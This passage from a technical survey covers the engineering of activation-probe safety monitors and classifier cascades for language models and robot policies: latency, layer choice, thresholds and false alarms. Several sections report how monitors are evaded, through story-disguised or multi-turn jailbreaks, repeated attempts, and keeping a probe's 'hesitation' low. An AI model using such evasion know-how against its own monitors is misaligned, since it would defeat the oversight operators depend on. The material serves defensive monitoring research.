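2. Collect paired scores by running the same inputs through the original and the quantized model. If the monitor reads generated text, both models should process the same saved tokens, so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison.
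3. Fit a straight line to the pairs, s_quantized ≈ a + c·s_original. If the points lie close to a rising line, the scores still carry the same information and the monitor only needs a new threshold, initially a + cτ. Wide scatter means that the probe itself needs repair.
4. Set the final threshold with normal inputs that the quantized model has processed. With 10,000 independent inputs, a target of 1 percent false alarms leaves a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000, the margin is about 0.6 points.
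5. If the scatter is wide, realign the activations or retrain the probe.
6. Test the monitor on new cases at the chosen threshold, and count how many individual verdicts changed. Test the model's behaviour separately.

Varshney recommends the regression in step 3 because it helps distinguish translation from attenuation before anyone changes the monitor. Khatri recommends counting individual verdicts because overall accuracy understated the number of changes by a factor of two to nine.

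For realignment, Duan fits a map A that converts the altered model's activations back towards the original ones. This needs pairs of activations but no labels. The frozen probe then scores Ax instead of x. If A is a matrix, this adds no work at run time, because

w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x,

and the engineer can compute Aᵀw in advance. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Duan also seems to have tried it only on fine-tuned models.

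Retraining a monitor requires labelled examples but not access to the original model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained its probes for false statements directly on the activations of NF4 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Monitors that compare activations with a record from training are simpler to update. The engineer runs the training data through the quantized model to make a new record. Monitors that record on-off patterns may need this less often, because they store only one bit per neuron, and quantization can change that bit only if the neuron's value is close to zero.

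### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested an activation monitor, with its original threshold, on a quantized robot policy or driving model running on its intended embedded computer. Most existing tests use language models, and several only simulate the rounding. An embedded accelerator may handle large values, intermediate sums and unsupported operations differently from the simulation.

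A suitable experiment would vary the sources of error separately. Testing weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, activations at 16 and 8 bits, and the monitor at 16 and 8 bits gives 12 combinations. Each should process the same recorded inputs, first with the original threshold and then after recalibration. Running the 16-bit version on both the workstation and the embedded computer would show how much of the change comes from the new hardware.

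The results should include detection and false alarm rates at both thresholds as well as AUROC. To distinguish a 1 percent false alarm rate from a 1.5 percent rate, the experimenters would need roughly 8,000 independent normal inputs per combination, or somewhat fewer if they compare verdicts input by input. Consecutive camera frames are too similar to count as independent, so the recordings would have to cover many different scenes, even though a camera running at ten frames a second records 8,000 frames in about 13 minutes.

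## Where to place the monitor

A designer has to decide which layer the monitor reads, when it reads it, and which processor computes the score. These decisions affect one another. A late layer may give a more accurate score but leaves less time before the output is ready, and a monitor on a separate processor has to wait for its input to arrive.

### How much time an early layer leaves

A transformer computes its layers in order, so a probe on layer l can start while later layers are still running. If all L layers take equally long and the whole pass takes T, the probe has about

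slack = (1 − l/L) T

before the model finishes. Suppose a pass through a 32-layer model takes 26 ms, a realistic time on an RTX 3090. A probe on layer 16 has 13 ms, a probe on layer 24 has 6.5 ms, and a probe on the last layer has none. If the output has to wait for the verdict, the monitor delays it only by the part that doesn't fit:

added delay = max(0, T_capture + T_monitor − slack).

Using the slack requires software that starts the probe in parallel with the model and waits for its result only before releasing the output. The inline probes in *Undercurrent* don't benefit from the slack, because the model pauses at the hook until the probe returns.

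The formula also assumes that the monitor doesn't slow down the remaining layers. On a Jetson Orin NX, a sparse autoencoder would compete with the language model for memory bandwidth during decode, so running the two in parallel would save little time. Slack is most useful when the monitor uses hardware that the model leaves idle, such as a second processor.

Robot policies can leave slack even after the last layer of their language model, because a second network then generates the movements. In the fast version of π0 described earlier, the parts that come from PaliGemma take about 17 of the 27.3 ms on an RTX 4090, which leaves about 10 ms for a probe on their output. VLA-TuG, the probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reads features from this part of the policy, at layer 18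 of π0.5 or layer 16 of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. *SAFE* instead reads features just before the policy converts them into movements, which leaves almost no slack.

The fast version of π0 mostly skips layer 18, so a similarly optimised π0.5 would probably need a probe on an earlier layer.

### What an early layer costs in accuracy

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the strongest evidence for reading many layers. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. A probe on all layers let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers consistently let more through.

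*Undercurrent* trained probes to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's activations at the last prompt token and found little difference between single layers. AUROC was 0.816 at layer 0 and between 0.838 and 0.854 at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11. With 300 test comments, the sampling error is about 0.02, so the test cannot rank the four later layers. If they are equivalent, a designer should choose layer 3, which leaves two thirds of the forward pass as slack.

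Results from larger models fall between these two. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a monitor by Ant Group that reads three layers by default, one each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. Reading three layers instead of only the last raised AUROC from 0.965 to 0.968 for unsafe answers and from 0.775 to 0.796 for hallucinations. Reading eight layers raised the hallucination score only slightly further, to 0.799.

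*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) examined whether a vision-language model's errors come from misreading the image or from missing knowledge. It compared the layers 1, 4, 8 and 12 places below the last. The layer 8 below was the best or nearly the best single layer in most tests, though combining layers worked better. In the 32-layer example, the layer 8 below the last is layer 24, which leaves 6.5 ms of slack.

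For robot policies, Park and colleagues tested the layers of OpenVLA. The better layers were within about 3 percent of one another in balanced accuracy, and averaging over layers did at least as well as the best single layer. Podolinsky and colleagues did not compare layers systematically, and SAFE left combining layers to future work.

The tests differ in difficulty, which may explain much of the disagreement. When a monitor has to stop deliberate attacks at a 0.1 percent refusal rate, its performance depends on a few hard cases. An extra layer may help with those cases without changing AUROC much, so designers should compare layers at the threshold they plan to use.

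Reading all layers doesn't have to use up the slack if the probe is linear. Its score is a sum with one term per layer:

score = b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L.

The GPU can compute each layer's term as soon as that layer is ready, so only the last term remains when the model finishes. This takes one small operation per layer, and these operations should be part of the CUDA graph to avoid launching each one separately. A monitor that feeds all layers into a non-linear network usually has to wait for the last layer.

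### Reading the prompt or the answer

A probe on the last prompt token can produce a score before the model begins its answer. That token's activations can be enough because attention lets them carry information from the whole prompt. In a demonstration of *Undercurrent*, a probe on GPT-2 gave an insulting prompt a toxicity score of 0.991 during prefill. The program stopped after one generated token, a line break.

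Such a probe can catch a recognisably harmful request, but not a false statement that the model makes halfway through its answer. It can also miss a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a harmful question across several functions in a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. These attacks often become detectable only when the model starts reassembling the question.

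Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate classifiers for prompts and answers with one that monitors the answer in the context of the prompt. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from 18.7 to 8.9 per million attack attempts. These rates come from only 13 and 2 vulnerabilities, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. These were text classifiers, but the reason for monitoring the answer applies to probes as well.

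A monitor that reads every generated token can notice a problem in the answer earliest, but it also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 100,000, and these errors are independent, it flags about 1 percent of 1,000-token answers. Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens removes isolated spikes. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on averages over 16 tokens and use a running average in operation, which requires storing only one number per conversation. At 80 ms per token, 16 tokens take 1.3 seconds, so averaging can delay an alarm far more than computing the score does.

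A monitor may be able to predict unsafe output before it appears in the text. The SingProbe paper reports a test on 500 prompts, each followed by the harmless beginning of an answer. The probe gave a score at the end of each beginning, and the model then continued each answer eight times. Another guard model judged 2 percent of the continuations unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43 percent in the highest-scoring group. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, since the probe could be recognising a harmful request instead of predicting the answer.

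SingProbe's published accuracy on prompts also depends on reading the answer. Its average F1 score on prompts, which combines precision and detection rate, is 0.867, almost matching the best separate guard's 0.871. But this score comes from averaging the probe's readings over an answer of up to 512 tokens. An operator who wants to block a prompt before the answer starts needs to test the probe's accuracy at that point. Running SingProbe during prefill as well raised the time to the first token by about 1 to 2 percent with 8,192-token prompts, although the variation between runs was sometimes larger than the increase.

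### Reading every k-th token

A monitor that reads only every k-th token needs 1/k of the computation of one that reads every token. If a problem starts at a random point and remains visible, the next reading comes (k − 1)/2 tokens later on average. With k = 8 and 80 ms per token, the average delay is 0.28 seconds and the maximum is 0.56 seconds. If the signal lasts only m tokens, and m is smaller than k, the chance of reading at least one of them is m/k, so with k = 8 the monitor would miss a two-token signal three times out of four.

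Averaging lengthens the delay. A 16-reading average spans 16 tokens if the monitor reads every token, but about 120 tokens, or almost 10 seconds, if it reads every eighth token.

Skipping tokens helps a slow monitor on another processor more than a linear probe on the GPU, which needs almost no computation anyway. The deliberately slow probe in the *Undercurrent* tests could have kept up with GPT-2 by reading every third token. It would have read fewer activations than it did with a full queue, but at regular intervals, so the longest gap between readings would have been known in advance.

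A robot policy can produce several actions each time it runs, so a monitor has fewer chances to read its internal states. In simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, GR00T-N1.7 produced eight actions at a time, enough for 400 ms. The policy took 54 ms to run and the probe took 0.12 ms on a GPU, so the probe's result was ready before the robot carried out the eight actions. Skipping every second reading would save 0.12 ms each time but could delay an alarm by 400 ms.

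### Why the model keeps writing after an alarm

An alarm in vLLM usually comes too late to prevent the next token. If the probe detects a problem while the engine is computing token 50, the engine can't remove that request from the batch halfway through the pass, and it usually computes token 51 as well.

If vLLM's engine runs in a separate process from the monitor's control code, *Undercurrent* stores the activations in the engine's process and collects them after each output, which can lengthen the delay by up to one more step. Under heavy load, the model may produce a few extra tokens. With the Hugging Face library, which handles one request at a time in this system, the program checks for an alarm before producing each further token.

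The extra tokens don't have to reach the user. If the server always holds back the latest three tokens, it can discard them when an alarm arrives. At 80 ms per token, the user sees the start of the answer 0.24 seconds later, but the text then appears at its normal speed. An agent that runs commands needs the same precaution, because the last few tokens may complete a command.

### The same GPU or the host CPU

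The GPU that runs the model already holds the activations, so running the monitor there avoids copying them and lets the monitor be part of the CUDA graph. The host CPU is a reasonable alternative for a small monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues timed several robot monitors on both. The table also shows how much memory each monitor needs to score an episode.

| Monitor | Memory | Time on GPU | Time on CPU |
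|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE-MLP | 6.3 MB | 0.034 ms | 0.032 ms |
| ActProbe | 0.09 MB | 0.15 ms | 0.11 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | 26.2 MB | 0.066 ms | 0.86 ms |
| VLA-TuG | 26.5 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.94 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 302 MB | 0.41 ms | 5.37 ms |
| Euclidean distance to stored examples | 3,056 MB | 13.19 ms | 368.83 ms |

VLA-TuG was trained on an RTX 4090, and the CPU is not named. The two smallest monitors ran slightly faster on the CPU, probably because launching work on the GPU takes longer than the work itself. Monitors that need more data benefit much more from the GPU's faster memory. On the CPU, comparing each activation with stored examples takes almost all of the 400 ms between policy runs.

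ActProbe's times here also support the earlier estimate that its original 3 ms was mostly software overhead.

VLA-TuG reads 6,144 numbers per policy run, or 12 kilobytes at 16 bits, so copying them to the CPU requires little bandwidth. The larger risk is that the CPU may be busy with other work, as it was in Swami's Jetson tests. A designer who moves a monitor to the CPU should reserve a core for it and measure the monitor while all the robot's other software is running.

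Running the monitor on the CPU protects it from some failures that would stop the GPU. If the GPU hangs, a monitor running on it stops too. On a server, the model then produces no more text, which is usually safe, but a robot may continue with the rest of its current action chunk. Software on the CPU can detect that no new activations have arrived and stop the robot's arm. A power failure or an operating-system crash would still disable both processors.

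### A separate safety controller

A safety controller is a small computer, with its own clock and often its own power supply, that can stop a machine even if the main computer fails. No one appears to have published a test of an activation monitor on one. The controller could run a simple monitor, since the range check described earlier would take a 100 MHz microcontroller only about 0.2 ms for 1,024 neurons, but sending the activations to the controller may take much longer.

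An activation with 4,096 16-bit entries takes up 8,192 bytes. A classic CAN bus, common in vehicles, carries at most 1 megabit per second and would need more than 65 ms to transfer it. Ethernet at 100 megabits per second would need about 0.7 ms. Sending an activation for each of hundreds of image tokens would be impractical on either.

A more practical design would compute the score on the GPU and send only the score and a step number to the controller. The controller could stop the machine if the score is too high, late, missing or not a valid number. It would not detect a GPU fault that produces a plausible but wrong score. To reduce this risk, the GPU could regularly score a stored test activation, and the controller could compare the result with the known answer. This would test the monitor's calculation but not the capture of live activations.

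### A text filter on its own processor

Some designers avoid the capture problem by filtering text before it reaches the model. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter that uses two processors. A simple classifier on an Intel Xeon CPU screens each prompt. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.70, the filter passes the prompt to a 322-million-parameter model on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a neural processing unit (NPU).

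In a live test on 130 prompts, the filter took 41.6 ms on average, and the 95th percentile was 76.3 ms. Chen gives 50 ms as a typical limit for such a filter, but applies the limit only to the average when choosing the confidence threshold. The prompts that needed the NPU took 89.5 ms:

- 38.9 ms for the first check on the CPU
- 28.8 ms to send the prompt to the NPU
- 21.8 ms for the model on the NPU

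Copying the data to the NPU took only 0.82 ms of the 28.8 ms. Nearly all the rest was communication between programs, which closer integration could reduce.

These times also show when the first check is worthwhile. Sending every prompt straight to the NPU would take 28.8 + 21.8 = 50.6 ms. If a share p of prompts needs both stages, the average time is

38.9 + 50.6p,

which is less than 50.6 ms only if p is below 23 percent. In the live test, p was 5.4 percent. If the system could reach the NPU with only the 0.82 ms copy, sending every prompt there would take less than 23 ms, and the CPU stage would only slow it down.

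The NPU model's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of prompt. Chen trained it mainly to distinguish legitimate legal and compliance questions in Chinese from harmful requests that use similar words. On 607 new prompts of this kind, it was right 98.9 percent of the time and raised one false alarm on 238 harmless prompts (0.42 percent). The rule for choosing the confidence threshold penalises false alarms more heavily than missed violations but sets no maximum false alarm rate.

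The two-stage filter raised no false alarms on the 48 harmless prompts in the live test, but with so few prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. In a larger offline test at the same confidence threshold, 2.5 percent of harmless prompts set off an alarm.

The specialised NPU model classified only 56.8 percent of 2,100 general safety questions correctly. Training it on a wider mix of examples raised this to 65.1 percent, which is still below the 67 percent that a filter accepting every question would have scored, because 1,406 of the questions were safe.

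### Built-in monitors and separate filters

Chen objects that a built-in probe can produce a result only after the model has started processing the prompt, and that it works only with models whose activations are accessible. A separate prompt filter can protect any model, including one that the operator accesses over the internet, whereas SingProbe had to be adapted to each of 29 open models. But a prompt filter doesn't process the model's answer, so it can't detect a hallucination or an attack that becomes visible only as the model responds.

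No test appears to compare COGNIT-Guard and SingProbe on the same data, but SingProbe's developers compared it with separate guard models that read answers. SingProbe reached an average F1 score of 0.873 on unsafe answers when attached to the larger of two Ling models, and 0.851 when attached to the smaller, Ling-3.0-tiny. The best separate guard reached 0.860.

The size of the monitored model mattered more when the model wrote the answers itself. The developers compared four detectors, scoring each against the majority vote of the other three. SingProbe had the highest F1 score on the larger model and the lowest on the smaller one. Majority votes are imperfect labels, but the result makes sense for a monitor that depends on the model's activations.

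An operator with enough hardware can combine both kinds of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Because the probe tended to make different mistakes, combining it with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. Choosing between them is harder on an embedded computer, because it can often run only a small model, whose activations may give a built-in monitor less useful information, and a separate filter has to share the same limited memory and power.

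## How much detection a latency budget buys

A monitor can use extra time to wait for more tokens or camera frames before it decides, or to pass difficult cases to a larger model. Either may improve detection. A better way of combining the scores a probe already produces can also improve detection, and it adds almost no time.

### Combining token scores

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. Suppose harmless tokens score 0, harmful tokens score 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds 0.5. The table shows how many harmful tokens in a row would set off the alarm after a long harmless passage.

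| Rule | After 1,000 harmless tokens | After 900,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean of all tokens | 1,001 | 900,001 |
| Attention, with harmful tokens weighted 150 times as much | 7 | 6,001 |
| Highest mean of any ten-token window | 6 | 6 |
| Highest moving average, with half the weight on the newest token | 2 | 2 |
| Highest single token | 1 | 1 |

An attention probe can discount harmless tokens, but enough of them still outweigh a short harmful passage. The last three rules avoid this because earlier text can lower the score only briefly. If the model is generating a token every 80 ms, the ten-token window raises the alarm 0.4 seconds later than the single-token rule. When the monitor reads a prompt, which the model processes many tokens at a time, the choice of rule affects accuracy much more than delay.

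Rules that need only a few tokens are also more sensitive to chance spikes, which are more numerous in long inputs. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms and missed attacks on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their long harmless prompts consisted mostly of code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by placing harmful requests before, after or between pieces of code. They trained all but one of the probes below on short prompts only.

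| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax probe, highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
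| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, a probe that applied attention within ten-token windows came close to a full language model. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The moving-average probe was the least usable. Besides raising false alarms on code, it flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

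None of these rules has to slow down as the text gets longer. An attention probe appears to need all earlier tokens, since each new token changes everyone's share of the weight. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers per set of attention weights, the current average A and the total weight Z. When a new token arrives with attention score s and value v, the monitor computes

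Z_new = Z + e^s,

A_new = A + (e^s / Z_new)(v − A).

The monitor can then discard the token's activation. The millionth token takes as many steps as the tenth, which makes worst-case execution time easier to analyze. The monitor should store the logarithm of Z, because Z can grow too large for the number format. The windowed version must also store the last ten tokens' scores and weights.

The best rule depends on where the evidence lies. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for recognising high-stakes conversations and got nearly the opposite ranking. The mean, attention and softmax rules did best (softmax weights each token by its own score). Maximum-based rules did worse on most datasets, and using the last token alone did poorly throughout. A request for malware can fit in one sentence, but whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on the whole conversation.

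Training also affects how early a monitor can raise an alarm. Developers usually label whole conversations, so a harmful and a harmless conversation may begin with the same words but have different labels. Ordinary training pushes the score for that shared beginning towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position's training error in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can score the beginning as safe and raise its score once harmful content appears. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which matters because one alarm blocks the rest of the answer. In their tests, this weighting and the 16-token average each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

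### What a second stage adds

In the two-threshold cascade described earlier, Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage. When the probe deferred about 8 percent of cases to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. They report that a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its inference cost.

These two figures are inconsistent if every case takes the same amount of compute, because deferring 8 percent of cases would then use 8 percent of the compute, not 2 percent. They may describe different settings of the cascade, or the deferred prompts may be shorter than average. An appendix gives a different deferral rate, about 3 percent, for what seems to be the same setting. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the evidence doesn't firmly establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash, but it does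 suggest that the cascade is about as accurate with a small fraction of the compute.

A second stage can help only with the cases it receives. If the probe flags a share a of attacks by itself and defers a share m, and the second stage catches a share d of those, the cascade detects

a + m·d.

Suppose the probe flags 50 percent of attacks, defers 30 percent to a second stage and lets 20 percent through. If the second stage catches 90 percent of the attacks it receives, total detection is 77 percent. Giving the second stage more time cannot raise detection above 80 percent unless the probe defers more cases.

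Attackers can exploit this limit by writing prompts that the probe confidently scores as harmless. To test disguised attacks, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as parts of a story. The windowed attention probe missed 42 percent of these prompts and Flash missed 21 percent. When attacks were spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26 percent and Flash missed 14 percent. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

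An attacker may be able to get past a monitor just by trying repeatedly. After the researchers optimised the instructions to the attacking model, 26 percent of single attempts bypassed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Repeating such attempts worked better than letting the attacking model learn from its failures. If every attempt had an independent 26 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some requests are much harder to disguise than others. Choosing thresholds at random to meet a compute budget can make repetition more effective, because the same prompt may pass on a second try. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend fixed thresholds.

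*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports better results against human attackers. Its production cascade uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to select exchanges for a text classifier, then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, without blocking anything. The probe escalated 5.5 percent of traffic, and the complete cascade would have refused 0.05 percent. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 percent of the escalated traffic, which was too much for an operator to block outright but little enough to check.

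The cascade used 3.5 percent as much compute as the previous generation of classifiers. This is consistent with the roughly 1 percent overhead mentioned earlier, which is relative to the compute for running Claude.

A comparison with an earlier cascade confirms that the second stage uses almost all of the new cascade's compute. The earlier cascade had a small language model in place of the probe and used 27.8 percent as much compute as the previous generation. Its first stage accounted for 77 percent of this. The other 23 percent paid for checking about 10 percent of traffic, so checking 5.5 percent should take

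27.8 × 0.23 × 5.5/10 ≈ 3.5 percent,

which leaves practically nothing for the probe. The saving came at no clear loss of accuracy, although the refusal rate was slightly higher than the earlier cascade's 0.036 percent.

Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the production cascade in about 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, after finding five in the earlier cascade in 569,000 attempts. These are too few vulnerabilities to show which cascade is more secure. Cunningham and colleagues also set a higher threshold for a successful attack than the Gemini test did. They counted an attack as serious only if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, while the Gemini test counted a single harmful answer. Their system monitors the answer as well as the prompt, which gives it a second chance to detect a disguised request.

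The second stage can be useful even if it is less accurate than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues sent a fixed share of cases, those with probe scores closest to the median, to a language model and averaged the two scores. This improved on the probe even when the language model was a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which by itself performed worse than the probe, so the two monitors evidently made different mistakes.

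### Average delay and worst delay

Suppose a probe takes 0.1 ms and sends 8 percent of cases to a second stage that takes 200 ms. The average time is

0.1 + 0.08 × 200 = 16.1 ms,

but a deferred case takes 200.1 ms. The median is 0.1 ms and the 99th percentile is 200.1 ms, so none of the usual summaries is close to the average. To bring the 99th percentile down to 0.1 ms, the probe would have to defer fewer than 1 percent of cases.

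The cascade increases throughput. A GPU that runs one 200 ms check at a time can handle 5 cases a second if it checks all of them, and about 62 if it checks 8 percent. Throughput is what matters for a server with spare time on each request. Under a hard deadline of 100 ms, the cascade fails on every deferred case because the check takes 200 ms.

Those cases may also arrive together. A car camera that delivers ten frames a second may show the same unusual scene in all of them, and the probe may defer every one. Frames then arrive every 100 ms, while each check takes 200 ms. If the second stage processes them in order, it finishes checking the tenth frame 1.1 seconds after that frame arrived. The 8 percent average does not show this backlog. Always checking the newest frame and discarding the others that are waiting would keep the delay to about 300 ms, but would leave some suspicious frames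 unchecked.

A cascade can still work under a hard deadline if the machine has a safe action to take while the second stage runs. The deadline then applies to the probe and the switch to the safe action, and the second stage only determines when normal operation resumes. On a chatbot server, the safe action is to hold back two or three tokens, as described earlier.

A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 2.8 metres during the check, so holding its speed while it waits could be dangerous. The safe action might be to slow down gently. But deferring 8 percent of frames at ten frames a second means 2,880 deferrals an hour. No passenger would accept braking that often, and a robot arm that paused that often would fail at many tasks. A probe in a moving machine therefore has to defer far fewer cases than one on a server, or the safe action has to be almost imperceptible.

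In the Gemini cascade, the probe can raise an alarm by itself when its score is very high, so the clearest attacks get the fastest response. In the production cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, every refusal has to go through the second stage, which reduces false alarms but slows every alarm. A robot or car would need the Gemini arrangement for emergencies, with an upper threshold high enough that the probe rarely raises a false alarm by itself.

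The 0.1 ms in the example covers the probe's computation but not the capture of its input. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested capture on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that took about 26 ms per request, and found no measurable delay for a single request. For a batch of eight, the delay from capturing one layer was 0.067 percent. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on text length. The paper doesn't name the GPU or include the time to run a probe, so the result offers little guidance for an embedded computer.

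### Probes that do more work on hard cases

Some monitors avoid calling a language model by making the probe itself adjustable. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that capture how neurons act in combination. For an activation z averaged over the prompt, the score is

w₀ + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r}·z)^k,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r runs over 64 learned directions u for each k. The monitor computes the linear part first and converts the score to a probability. If the probability is close to 0 or 1, it stops. Otherwise it adds the terms for k = 2, checks again, and continues until it is confident or has used all the terms. The developers train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so that stopping early still gives a sensible score.

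The additional terms improved detection only slightly. On a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, the full version raised the F1 score from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma-3-27B and from 86.7 to 88.1 on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-30B, the gain was less than 0.1 points. With early stopping, the monitor did about as well as the full version while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe.

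Counting parameters overstates the practical value of early stopping. On Gemma-3-27B, the full version has about 1.4 million parameters, or 2.8 megabytes at 16 bits. Even at the memory bandwidth of a Jetson Orin NX, reading them takes 0.03 ms. If the CPU has to read the score after each step to decide whether to continue, the waiting could easily take longer than the arithmetic that early stopping saves. Under a deadline, computing every term every time is probably better, because it is more accurate and takes the same number of steps for every input.

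*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models, which refine a whole draft over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. A linear probe scores the draft at every step. The monitor counts the steps at which the score lies within a small margin of the decision boundary, which Liu and colleagues call hesitation. If the count exceeds a limit, a larger probe examines the stretch of steps that contains the hesitation. Otherwise, the linear probe decides by majority vote.

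Hesitation is a good sign that the linear probe will be wrong, since the probe's F1 score was about 30 points lower on the prompts with the most hesitation than on those with the least. Using the count to decide when to run the larger probe improved F1 by 1.4 to 3.5 points over the best of eight other probe-based monitors when training and test prompts came from the same dataset. In every test, the monitor used an average of fewer than 0.93 million parameters per prompt.

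The method has two drawbacks for a system with a deadline. The count is complete only when the model has finished refining the draft, so the evidence isn't available until the answer has been generated. Adversarial prompts also tend to be sent to the larger probe, which is the slower route. Between 64 and 88 percent of the prompts the monitor escalated were adversarial, compared with 47 percent of the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to keep hesitation low to avoid the larger probe.

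A larger probe is also a weaker second stage than a language model when inputs differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues trained their monitor and Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small guard model, on one dataset and tested them on another. The two had performed about equally on familiar data, but on the new dataset the guard reached an F1 score of 80.4 and the monitor between 71.6 and 75.3. If the latency budget allows a language model, it seems most worthwhile for unfamiliar inputs.

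### False alarms per hour

A monitor that checks ten frames a second, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame, raises 36 false alarms an hour. That makes it useless for emergency braking, although a 0.1 percent rate would be excellent for a prompt filter.

Requiring two alarms in a row is an obvious remedy. If errors in successive frames were independent, the rate would fall to

0.001 × 0.001 × 36,000 = 0.036 an hour,

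or one false alarm every 28 hours. The price is at least one frame of delay.

As with *TERMon*, however, false alarms would probably cluster in successive frames. If a false alarm has a 50 percent chance of recurring in the next frame, the 36 false alarms form about 18 runs an hour, of which about 9 last two frames or more. Requiring two alarms in a row would then halve the number of interventions instead of reducing it a thousandfold. Before relying on such a rule, an engineer should measure how long false alarms last in recordings from the actual camera.

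The delay can also exceed one frame. If the monitor detects a real problem in 80 percent of frames, with each frame independent, a single-frame rule takes 1.25 frames on average to raise an alarm and a two-in-a-row rule takes 2.8, a difference of about 160 ms at ten frames a second. The wait could be much longer if the misses cluster, as false alarms do.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that get several attempts at a task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a 5 percent false alarm rate per attempt becomes 40 percent over ten independent attempts. The figure could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, depending on how the errors overlap. An operator therefore can't predict from the rate per attempt alone how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

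### Setting a threshold from limited data

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses a method that guarantees a limit on false alarms with a stated confidence. The engineer first decides what counts as one case, such as a whole task including all its attempts. The monitor then scores a set of normal cases that played no part in training, and the engineer keeps the highest score from each. If the threshold is the largest of these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm only above it, the probability that the true false alarm rate exceeds α is at most

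(1 − α)^m,

where m is the number of normal cases. For 95 percent confidence, this has to be 5 percent or less, so m must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α):

| False alarm limit | Independent normal cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With more cases than the minimum, the engineer can use the second-largest score or a lower one, and so detect more real problems under the same limit. The guarantee holds for any score distribution, as long as the calibration cases are independent and later cases come from the same distribution.

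The second assumption failed in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. The monitor predicted whether the agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, would carry them out. Each case had up to ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Using 100 normal cases for calibration, the method set the alarm threshold at the fifth-largest score, which should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9 percent. On new tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7 percent, nearly twice the 10 percent budget. If the new tasks had resembled the calibration tasks, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.2 percent.

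Detection was also poor. The monitor caught 20 of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the threshold for a 10 percent budget, and only two at the threshold for 5 percent. Another version of the probe caught none of the 38 at the stricter threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. AUROC can be high in such a case because it averages over all thresholds, most of which no operator could use.

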